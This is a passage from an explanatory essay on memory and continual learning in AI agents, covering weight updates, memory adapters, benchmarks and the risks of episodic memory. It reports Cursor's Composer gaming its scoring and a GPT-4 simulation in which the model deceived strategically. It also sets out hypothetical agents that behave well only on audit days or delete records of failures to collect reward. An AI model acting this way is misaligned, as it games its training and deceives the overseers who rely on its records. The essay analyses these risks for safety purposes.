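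Raising ε for the output weights alone takes little extra compute, and it removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable. The models, which had up to 12 billion weights, learned the new material as well as they did without the change. Repairing the affected weights afterwards recovered less than 5%, so the fix has to be made during training.

### One conversation as training data

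Even without forgetting, a single conversation doesn't teach a model much. Suri and Manocha (2026), in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, trained three small models on the conversations in the LoCoMo benchmark, then asked questions without supplying the text. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Training on the conversation | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
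|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| A small adapter | 1.1 | 21.7 | 8.9 |
| All weights | 33.3 | 38.9 | 36.7 |

Training an adapter did not help Gemma. Training all the weights worked much better, but scored only 5% to 8% on LongMemEval, which has longer chats than LoCoMo. Length alone may not explain the drop, since the researchers made eight passes over each LoCoMo conversation and only two over each LongMemEval chat.

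*Prometheus Mind* (Wind, 2026) reports a more extreme failure in an early version of a memory module for a frozen model. A network trained to pass stored facts to the model was right on 100% of its training facts and 0% of new ones. This is only one developer's report, but it shows that a small training set can completely fail to teach a general skill.

Another problem with using Monday's transcript as training data is that the backup rule appears perhaps once or twice among hundreds of lines of logs and commands. The transcript may also contain the agent's wrong guesses about the cause, and plain training on the text would make the model more likely to repeat those too.

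### One model for many users

When users share a model, a server can read the weights from memory once and apply them to a whole batch of requests from different people. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum essay on training after deployment, points out that separate weights for each user would prevent this.

Storage is also a problem. A model with 4 billion weights takes about 8 GB, so separate copies for a million users would need 8 petabytes. Suri and Manocha's adapters are about 7 MB each, so a million of them would need 7 terabytes, and all the users can share the main model.

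The alternative is to train one shared model on all customers' conversations. The model would then apply the backup rule to companies whose backups end at other times, and it might reveal one customer's private information to another.

Deleting a person's data is much harder once a model has trained on it. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. A company can delete an entry from a buffer, but the weights don't contain separate entries. In the toy model, both databases contributed to the value of 3 for "backup". The operator could subtract the change that the archive caused if there had been no training since, but any later training would have started from the altered weights. The dependable remedy is to restore a copy of the model saved before it trained on the data, then repeat the later training without that data.

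A private adapter makes deletion easier, since the company can remove the whole file. But to remove a single conversation, it would have to rebuild the adapter from the remaining ones. Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, avoids the problem by promising never to train models on the entries in its memory feature.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

Any change to the weights can also change behavior unrelated to what the model is learning. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says modern AI "relies on static weights to build trust". A model that learns continuously could behave differently for different users, which he considers a problem for security and consistency.

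The continual learning essay makes a similar point about safety. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, then test and release it on the assumption that its weights won't change. If the model later learns to classify a request differently, it may stop refusing requests it used to refuse reliably. The essay cites no case of this happening, but training on users' reactions has gone wrong in practice.

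*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two ways that Composer, the model in Cursor's programming tool, learned to avoid bad scores. At first, the developers discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Its rate of editing would have collapsed if the developers had not noticed and changed the scoring.

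Cursor caught the second problem by monitoring one model that many people used. A company that trained a separate model for each customer would have to look for such problems in every model, with far less data on each.

### Retraining in batches

Cursor's method is a fast form of periodic fine-tuning. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, the company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards and computes new weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

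The company reports that, in a comparison between versions on real users, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the code and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The gains are modest, but they were measured on people doing their normal work, which is hard to simulate.

The method works because it averages over many people. Jackson and colleagues note that the reward signal is noisy and needs large batches. Datawizz (2026), which sells software for similar retraining loops, lists drift, regressions, and overfitting to recent traffic among the known ways these loops fail.

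Batch retraining is therefore a poor way to remember what happened on Monday. If thousands of users had trouble with conflicting jobs, it could teach a model to check for them, but the time one company's backup ends would hardly affect the average. Batch retraining resembles the brain's slow learning system, but it has no fast system to complement it.

### Editing one fact

Knowledge editing aims at a single fact instead. Kevin Meng and colleagues developed a well-known method for GPT models in 2022. It first finds a layer that strongly affects the model's answer to a prompt such as "The nightly backup ends at". Within that layer, a list of numbers k represents the subject, and a weight matrix W turns k into an output. The method works out which output v would lead to the new answer, then changes W so that k produces v. In simplified form:

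W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, but the edit can also change the output for other subjects. If another subject's list k′ has the same Euclidean length as k, its output changes by (v − Wk) × cos(k, k′). For example, if "the archive backup" has a cosine of 0.5 with "the nightly backup", its output changes by half as much. The full method reduces this effect by accounting for how the lists for many other subjects are distributed.

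A knowledge edit could change the backup's end time from 02:00 to 02:30, but the model might not infer that the nightly job has to start later. The edit also doesn't record when the time changed or what it was before. And somebody has to extract the fact from the event first, much as they would for a buffer entry. Knowledge editing is therefore better suited to correcting errors than to preserving experiences.

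### Learning to answer without the notes

In context distillation, a teacher model reads a text and answers many questions about it. A student model gets the same questions without the text, and training adjusts its weights, or an adapter, to make the teacher's answers more likely:

loss = −log p_student(answer | question)

The student practices using the facts, while plain training on a transcript mostly teaches it to continue the transcript. For Monday's session, the questions could include both "What does the backup block?" and "What must the nightly job wait for?", so the student learns the relationship in both directions.

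What the student learns depends on the questions. If none of them covers what the agent checked before it found the backup, the student may learn nothing about those checks. Lampinen and colleagues found the same weakness in ordinary training. Because of this weakness, a saved transcript remains useful after distillation.

The start-up Engram (2026) bases its business on anticipating an organization's questions. One of its founders had earlier developed a method called Cartridges. According to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, Cartridges generates artificial conversations about a collection of documents and uses them to train a compact attention cache. Later requests reuse this cache, so the model doesn't have to process the documents each time. Cartridges doesn't change the model's weights, but it still creates the memory by training on questions prepared in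 advance.

### Models that update while they read

In test-time training, a model changes some of its own weights during use. The continual learning essay describes Titans, a design from Google Research that contains a small memory network for this purpose. As the model reads, it turns the text into pairs of keys and values. The memory network tries to produce each value v from its key k, and its weights M then change according to its error. Without some refinements, the update is

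M ← (1 − α)M − η∇‖M(k) − v‖²

A surprising passage causes a large error, which leads to a large change in the memory network's weights. The constant α makes older content fade. To recall something, the model passes a query through the memory network. In the full design, the model also adjusts how much it learns and how much older content fades as it reads, which it learns to do well through ordinary training beforehand.

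A fine-tuned version of Titans stayed above 90% accuracy at a million tokens on a test that requires combining facts scattered through a long text. The largest model in those experiments had only 760 million weights.

Nested learning, from the same researchers, adds several blocks of weights that update at different rates. Each block stays fixed for a stretch of text, then updates once based on the whole stretch. Fast blocks pick up new material, and over time some of it can reach the slower ones. The researchers tested this by teaching models to translate two languages with few written sources, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, the model forgot the first language when it learned the second. With three levels of memory, it did almost as well on both as when it learned one language alone.

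These results on forgetting are encouraging, though Goodhart says they don't resolve the problem. Models with ordinary attention were still better at finding a specific item in a text than the version of nested learning that doesn't use it.

Neither design by itself carries what the model learned in Monday's session over to Thursday's. The operator would have to save the changed weights when the session closes and load them again for the same company, which brings back the problems of storage, deletion and testing. A commenter on the essay adds that the training data may be unsuitable, because long training texts are mostly books and documents, which seldom show someone failing, getting feedback and improving.

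### CLAM

Suri and Manocha designed CLAM (Carried Latent Adapter Memory) to change a model's weights without any training at the time of use. It uses a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs weights for another network. They train the hypernetwork once for each base model, and it then produces an adapter from a user's conversations in a single pass.

CLAM first runs a session through the frozen model and collects the activations from every layer. The hypernetwork then compresses these into a fixed set of slots, each a vector.

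It then combines the new slots with those from earlier sessions. For each slot, a gate g between 0 and 1 decides how much to replace:

Q_t = normalize((1 − g_t)Q_{t−1} + g_t x_t)

Q_{t−1} is the slot's old content and x_t is what the hypernetwork has just read. Ignoring normalization, a slot whose gate stays at 0.01 keeps 82% of its original content after 20 sessions, and one whose gate stays at 0.1 keeps 12%. Some slots can therefore hold lasting facts while others follow recent changes. The old content also guides how the hypernetwork reads each new session, so x_t already depends on it.

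After the last session, a decoder turns the slots into an adapter. For one weight matrix W in each layer, it produces two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the program adds to W:

W′ = W + BA

For Gemma-2-2B, the adapter has 2.4 million parameters and modifies matrices that contain about 550 million. It stays the same size regardless of the number of sessions.

When a question q arrives, a simple buffer finds the five most similar passages from past sessions, C, each at most 1,800 characters long. The model answers with both kinds of memory:

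y ~ f_{θ+ΔW}(q, C)

Here ΔW is the adapter. The hypernetwork was trained by context distillation on about 900,000 synthetic examples. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions with the full history in its context, and the hypernetwork learned to produce adapters that let the smaller model give the same answers without that history.

### What the adapter added

The researchers compared the adapter and the buffer, separately and together, with several memory systems. Mem0 was the strongest competitor on LoCoMo. These are the percentages of correct answers:

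| Test | Model | Adapter alone | Buffer alone | Both | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Gemma-2-2B | 21.9 | 40.6 | 47.7 | 41.8 |
| LoCoMo | Qwen3-4B | 22.0 | 40.6 | 51.6 | 50.4 |
| LoCoMo | Mistral-7B | 23.8 | 47.7 | 55.3 | 43.2 |
| LongMemEval | Gemma-2-2B | 15.6 | 35.3 | 39.3 | 25.6 |
| LongMemEval | Qwen3-4B | 15.0 | 41.6 | 43.4 | 49.7 |
| LongMemEval | Mistral-7B | 15.6 | 46.8 | 53.2 | 32.9 |

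The adapter is a weak memory on its own, but it improved the buffer's score in every row. On LoCoMo, the gain was 7 to 11 points, clearly larger than chance would explain. On LongMemEval, where the sample was only 173 questions, the gain could be chance for Gemma and Qwen and is borderline for Mistral.

With Qwen, Mem0 beat CLAM by 6.4 points on LongMemEval, but the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. CLAM's 1.2-point lead on LoCoMo with the same model is no more certain. CLAM built the memory of a LoCoMo conversation in 10 seconds, compared with 200 seconds for Mem0.

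The adapter helped most on the 36% of LoCoMo questions for which the search of the buffer missed the evidence, adding 12 to 15 points. When the researchers put the right passages into the context, the adapter still added about 5 points for Gemma and Qwen, but only 0.1 for Mistral. Suri and Manocha conclude that the adapter carries information that retrieval can't supply, such as patterns spread over several sessions.

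Results on the 27 questions in the LongMemEval sample that need information from several sessions support this conclusion. With the buffer alone, Gemma answered one correctly and the other two models answered three each. With the adapter, the three models answered seven, seven and nine. The numbers are small, but all three models improved on a kind of question that similarity search handles badly.

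The model still needed the buffer to recall exact details. When it used only the adapter, the grader accepted 22% to 24% of its answers on LoCoMo, but only 4% to 6% contained the expected wording. On questions about time, it scored between 5% and 10%. An adapter might therefore make the agent wary of moving overnight jobs, but the agent would still need a note to know that the limit is 02:00.

The adapter can also make answers worse when a fact changes. On questions about updated facts, adding it lowered Gemma's score from 62% to 52% and Qwen's from 62% to 55%, although Mistral's rose to 69%. With 29 questions, the drops may be due to chance, but they are consistent with the adapter sometimes retaining the old value.

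Some of the adapter's benefit may not come from memory. When the researchers discarded the slots' earlier content at every session, the adapter alone still scored 17% with Gemma and Qwen, and 24.1% with Mistral, slightly more than the full version. Without any adapter, the models scored 1% to 4%. So most of the adapter's score doesn't depend on carrying anything from one session to the next. Part of it may come from practice with this type of question, because the hypernetwork trained on a huge number of similar questions and every adapter includes a component shared by all conversations. The researchers showed that a random adapter scores almost nothing, but an adapter made from a different person's conversations would be a better comparison.

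The gate also contributed little. It improved the adapter's score by 0.5 to 1.3 points over a version that always replaced the old content.

CLAM is good evidence that a model can absorb a conversation into its weights in seconds, and fair evidence that this helps with patterns across sessions. But the models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters. A stronger model may make better use of a plain buffer, as Mistral did when it had the right passages, so an adapter may help it less.

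### Products that train on use

No released product appears to update a model's weights from one individual's use. The closest is Cursor's Composer model, which changes several times a day, but every user gets the same new version. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organizations.

Engram goes further and trains models on each customer organization's data. It is developing agents for the note-taking service Notion and, with Harvey, models that search a law firm's past cases. Its work with Microsoft 365 was still a pilot at the end of August 2026, according to AI Engineer. Engram said in its launch announcement that its models match or outperform frontier models with up to 100 times fewer tokens, but this claim needs an independent test. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* reports that Engram's founders also imagine a future in which everyone has a personal model that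 is always training.

Training for a whole organization avoids some of the obstacles, since employees share the cost of one set of weights and the company can test it before release. The engineer and her colleague would both benefit from what the model learned on Monday. But Engram's system for Harvey also uses written notes and document search, which is sensible because notes are quicker to correct. In the data pipeline example, if the backup moves to 02:30 on Wednesday, somebody can correct a note in a minute, while the trained model will keep the old time until its next update.

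## How dependence on a buffer limits an agent's autonomy

Suppose the data pipeline agent keeps its rule about the backup in a note. If the backup starts finishing at 02:30 and nobody corrects the note, the agent will keep scheduling jobs for 02:15. An operator can't leave an agent alone for long if people have to maintain its memory, however capable the model is.

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks*, uses a definition of autonomous AI as systems that can "plan, act in the world, and pursue goals". By that definition the agent was autonomous on Monday, when it traced the failed run to the backup with no memory of earlier sessions. But autonomy also has narrower senses, and a buffer affects each of them differently:

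- Endurance: the agent works for a long time without help.
- Learning on the job: the agent gets better at its work through its own experience.
- Control of the record: the agent decides what its memory contains.

An agent can have endurance without the other two. For example, it might work through the night unaided but have no trace of that work the next morning.

An agent needs the buffer for endurance only when a task outgrows the context window or runs over several sessions. While its weights are frozen, it depends entirely on the buffer to learn on the job. The operator's permissions determine how much control the agent has over the record.

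### The argument for a limit

The argument that a buffer keeps an agent dependent on people has four premises:

1. People learn much of a job only by doing it.
2. A frozen agent keeps from one session to the next only what a person or a program saved.
3. Some of what a worker learns is hard to put into words, and some of it looks unimportant at the time.
4. When the buffer lacks something the agent needs, the agent has to work it out again or a person has to supply it.

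If premise 3 covers a large part of a job, people have to keep helping the agent, even after years of service.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel popularized a version of this argument in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He describes spending probably more than a hundred hours on tools that use language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and rates the models five out of ten on these tasks. He writes that a model may start out better than an average person, but that the models didn't keep improving as his human editors did.

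He compares this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries to play once, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced. No student learns to play, however much the teacher refines the notes.

Patel's programming example is closer to the data pipeline. When he has Claude Code replace a long conversation with a summary, it often undoes a hard-won improvement because the summary omits the reason for the change. A schedule that lists 02:15 without a reason has the same problem.

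In a follow-up, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) recounts a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher replied that developers could easily train a model for that. Patel thinks this misses the point, since each laboratory prepares its slides differently and a job contains many such tasks. Building a separate training process for each would cost more than it saved, whereas a person learns such tasks from a few remarks and some practice.

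### How often a person has to step in

A rough calculation shows what this means for a supervisor. Suppose some piece of company knowledge matters r times a year. An employee with a good memory has to ask about it once. An agent also asks once, and then again each time its memory fails. If the memory works with probability c on each later occasion, the expected number of questions is

1 + (r − 1)(1 − c)

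For r = 20, an agent without memory asks 20 times. At c = 0.65, the earlier illustrative figure for saving, finding and using a fact, an agent with a buffer asks between seven and eight times. At c = 0.95 it asks about twice, which most supervisors would probably accept.

The formula assumes that the agent notices when it lacks something. On Thursday it may not notice, and then it will fail the job instead of asking the company a question.

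### How much of a job fits into notes

Playing the saxophone is unusually hard to teach through notes because it is a motor skill, and people can't learn motor skills by reading. A lot of office work is easier to write down, including the rule about the backup.

Patel's comparison also gives each student only one attempt, whereas an agent can try many times within a session. He reports that after he rewrites a model's bad paragraphs, its later suggestions in that session become good. But the model loses what it learned about his style when the session ends.

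The macrophage example is stronger because telling the cells apart depends partly on trained perception. A buffer could still hold labeled pictures from that laboratory, and a model that accepts images could compare new slides with them. An experiment would be needed to show whether the model would do as well as a technician with six months' practice, and Patel offers none.

The second half of premise 3 is harder to answer. If the software saves whole transcripts, nobody has to judge on Monday what will matter later, but the search still has to find the relevant passage on Thursday.

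### Whether memory is the main obstacle

Some forum writers who share much of Patel's outlook reply that other weaknesses usually limit an agent first. In mid-2025, coding agents could not match people who had three hours for a task, and mostly failed because they got confused or managed the work badly. Better memory would not have fixed either problem. These writers also think agents could probably learn Patel's podcast tasks through fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning, if somebody offered that training as an easy-to-use feature.

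They also think human learning on the job differs from reinforcement learning only in degree. A person notices that something went well or badly and adjusts. Reinforcement learning does something similar, but models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example.

This reply is weaker now than it was in 2025, because not knowing a particular workplace should account for a larger share of the remaining failures as models get confused less often on single tasks. The reply still corrects one exaggeration, since an agent that fails at a self-contained task in its first hour isn't failing for lack of six months' experience.

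An agent that learned by changing its weights could still depend on people. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that current methods still rely on people to feed the model neatly packaged data. A system that learned as people do would have to collect its own training data and work out what problem it was trying to solve. An agent with a buffer has to make similar choices when it decides what to save.

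Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more hopeful. In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that customers seldom complain that Claude Code lacks a year's experience at their company. A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, while the model reads the code into its context. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that programming is a special case because the code serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei answered that this concedes his point, since where such a memory exists, the model gets everything it needs from its context.

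The main issue in the exchange is how much of a job somebody has written down. Software companies record more than most, but even they leave gaps, as the unexplained 02:15 shows. For a job like video editing, Amodei expects the model to study past interviews and the history of edits, and to ask Patel and his staff questions. That would work for many preferences, but it requires the staff to answer.

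Amodei compares learning from context to human learning on the job, but calls it "a little weaker and a little short term". He thinks broad training and long contexts may be enough to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center". He also thinks there is a good chance that somebody will solve continual learning within a year or two. He gives about even odds that an AI editor as good as a human editor after six months is one to three years away. His company sells these models, but he works close to the research and says plainly that he is guessing.

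Patel gives AI an even chance of being able to learn on the job in any white-collar work by 2032. In December 2025, he expected a lab to release an early version in 2026, which would take another five to ten years to reach human level. Anthropic's Sholto Douglas had predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. That year is nearly over, and no released product seems to learn from one person's use by updating its weights, so Douglas's prediction looks too optimistic unless keeping good notes counts as a solution.

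The two sides' main points are compatible. Patel concedes that AI could automate many tasks without continual learning, and Amodei talks about trillions of dollars in revenue without it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a heavily redacted study's claim that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, models with frozen weights are already very useful, but people may still be supplying much of what those models don't retain.

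### Sixteen hours for a newcomer

The best-known evidence on endurance comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by the typical time people need, at which the agent should succeed half the time.

The calculation fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs and h is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

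P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half. For illustration, take β = 1 and a horizon of 16 hours. The agent then succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a person four hours.

Task-completion time horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

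Agents' endurance has increased more than a hundredfold since GPT-4 without any learning after deployment, so frozen weights do not necessarily limit agents to short tasks.

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, however, and agents usually finish them several times faster than people do. It is also a poor measure of learning on the job. METR runs each agent six times on each task, and the runs are independent, so an agent can't use what happened in one run to help it in the next. Keeping runs independent is good practice for measuring a model, but it excludes the experience that an employee gains by staying in a job.

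The people in the comparison were also newcomers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, timed people who knew the field but had no context for the particular task. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, and says that professionals familiar with similar work would probably be faster. METR (2026) also lists the lack of prior context among the ways its tasks differ from real work. A 16-hour horizon therefore means that the agent can often do what a capable newcomer could do in two working days, but it doesn't measure how the agent compares with someone who has held the job for two years.

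Adding up days of separate work doesn't make one long task. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each new problem makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Within one run, the agent's context can hold that history. If the work extends over three weeks and twenty sessions, the agent has to save the history to the buffer and read it back, and METR's time horizons don't measure what gets lost in the process.

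In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace workers. He relies partly on METR's own list of differences from real tasks: a program scores every answer, nobody else takes part, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. That conclusion seems too strong. A model that can finish two days of unfamiliar programming can do something that a model from 2023 could not, even if it would still make a poor colleague.

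### Messier work

Several results from 2026 suggest that agents do worse outside such tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities kept improving exponentially. The models' judgment lagged behind these abilities. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

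*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* looks at data OpenAI and Google have released about their internal AI use. It finds that agents at these companies handle much shorter tasks than METR's trend would suggest. At an 80% success rate, the task horizon on OpenAI's real tasks also grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

Limited memory is only one possible explanation for the gap between models' performance on tests and in real work. Real work depends on context that a test leaves out, but it also has vague goals, involves other people and lacks automatic scoring, and any of these could explain the gap. An evaluation designer with a year's experience at METR might do better than a model because of the context she has built up, or just because she has better taste.

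The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment where memory could plausibly matter more. Since May 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that a further 1% improvement takes roughly 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each per run. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress.

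Two of the project's most active contributors said that most of their time had gone into ideas that failed. The published list of 82 successes leaves out that experience, so an agent starting from the current record doesn't have it. This may be one reason why people benefit more than agents from larger budgets. METR didn't test this explanation, and the model itself clearly matters a lot, since newer models did better under the same conditions.

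A direct test would keep one model in the same job for several months. In the sixth month, researchers would give identical requests to the agent with all its notes, a copy with an empty buffer, and a person who had held the job equally long. The difference between the two agents would show how much the notes helped, and any lead the person had over the agent with notes would still need explaining. The number of requests for help would matter as much as the number of correct results. *Memento-Skills* and *Voyager* compared agents with and without some form of stored skills, but the first used exam questions and the second used a game. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison over months in a real job.

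### Who controls the record

Control of the record matters more for a frozen agent than for a person. If a colleague changed "02:00" to "01:00" in the engineer's notebook, the engineer might remember the original time. The agent has no memory of its own to check the note against. It can check the backup's log, but only if it has reason to doubt the note and the log still exists.

Transformer compares a language model that has memory to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Leonard's dependence on his notes is dangerous because other people use it to steer him, and at one point he leaves himself a misleading clue, knowing that he will later believe it.

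An operator can allow an agent to read its notes, add to them, or rewrite them freely. Even an agent that can rewrite its notes doesn't fully control them, because the operator can delete or replace the whole store. This limits the agent's autonomy, but it is also a safeguard for the people responsible for it.

### The dangers of a better memory

DeChant wrote in early 2025, when few agents had much memory, and wanted researchers to study its risks before it became common. The paper lists four risks.

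An agent can deny everything without any memory, but to deceive people over weeks it has to keep track of what it did and what it told them. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to act illegally in a simulation, deceived strategically about three times as often when it had a scratchpad. This is weak evidence about episodic memory, because GPT-4 used the scratchpad to reason within one session. Lying is also riskier for an agent if the operator can read its record, because the record contains evidence of the deception.

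An agent may also remember things that people want it to forget. A household robot could let one family member spy on another, and a company or government could collect what the robot has seen.

A third danger is that memory makes behavior harder to predict. DeChant imagines a robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbor. Later, when someone asks it to bake cookies, it walks into the neighbor's apartment because it missed that the owner had asked permission. Researchers have found that several hundred examples in a model's context can override its safety training, and a set of recalled episodes might do the same by accident.

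A buffer with 1,000 entries, five of which go into the context at a time, allows about 8.25 trillion combinations. Most are harmless or would never occur, but nobody can test them all before release.

The last danger is that a memory helps an agent understand its own situation better. If safety audits tend to happen on the first Monday of the month, an agent with bad aims could notice the pattern in its dated records and behave well on those days. An agent with frozen weights and no buffer can't learn this from experience.

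Frozen weights help with safety because many methods of evaluating and aligning models assume a static model, as the conference talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out. But a buffer weakens this advantage. The developers tested the model without the company's notes, or with different ones, and a year of entries can change what the agent does even though its weights stay the same.

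DeChant sees benefits as well. A person can't watch everything an agent does, so a reliable record helps people monitor the agent and explain its actions. Operators could also shape an agent's plans by choosing which episodes it keeps.

The paper's most interesting claim is that an agent's own past is the easiest information to keep from it, because general knowledge is all over the internet while the agent's history may exist only in its memory. This is truer of a chatbot than of an agent that works in a company's systems. If someone deletes all of that agent's notes about Monday, a job it scheduled that day for 02:15 will still be in the schedule. The agent may also have left comments in the code or messages to colleagues that it can find later.

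### Agents that write their own notes

From these dangers and benefits, DeChant derives four principles:

- People should be able to interpret an agent's memories.
- Users should be able to add and delete memories.
- The memories should be in a form that users can detach from the rest of the system.
- Agents should not be able to edit their memories.

Text notes fit the first three fairly well, since anyone with access can read the file, remove a line or take the whole file away.

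Current products mostly break the fourth principle. Claude saves topics during a chat, and coding agents rewrite their own note files. DeChant proposed the rule to prevent a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. For example, if the data pipeline agent earned a reward for every week in which its own memory showed no failed run, it could get the reward by deleting the record of Thursday's failure instead of doing the job better.

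The operator could remove that temptation by taking the score from the scheduler's log instead. A strict ban on writing would also mean that a person has to save or correct rules for the agent, which would lose most of what it could learn on the job. DeChant accepts that something must shape a memory when it is first stored, but wants the agent not to change it afterwards. However, a note about the backup's location stays useful only if somebody can update it when the backup moves.

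A sensible compromise would separate the record of events from the agent's notes. The surrounding software would automatically log every action in a file that the agent can read but not alter. The agent would keep its own notes, rewrite them as it liked, and link each one to the logged events it is based on. *Ground Truth First* found that agents answered questions about the past far better when software did the recording, so this arrangement should help the agent as well as its overseers. Version control comes close to this for note files, if the agent isn't permitted to rewrite the history.

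DeChant wants users to have complete control over what an agent retains, to protect their privacy, but also suggests that a government could inspect an agent's memories to check that nobody is using it for military purposes. These aims conflict if users can delete entries from the log, since a user with something to hide would delete exactly the episodes that the inspector needs. Keeping a copy that the user cannot delete would preserve the evidence, but also every private detail. The log could instead keep a dated marker wherever the user removed an episode, so that the inspector would know something is missing but not what it was.
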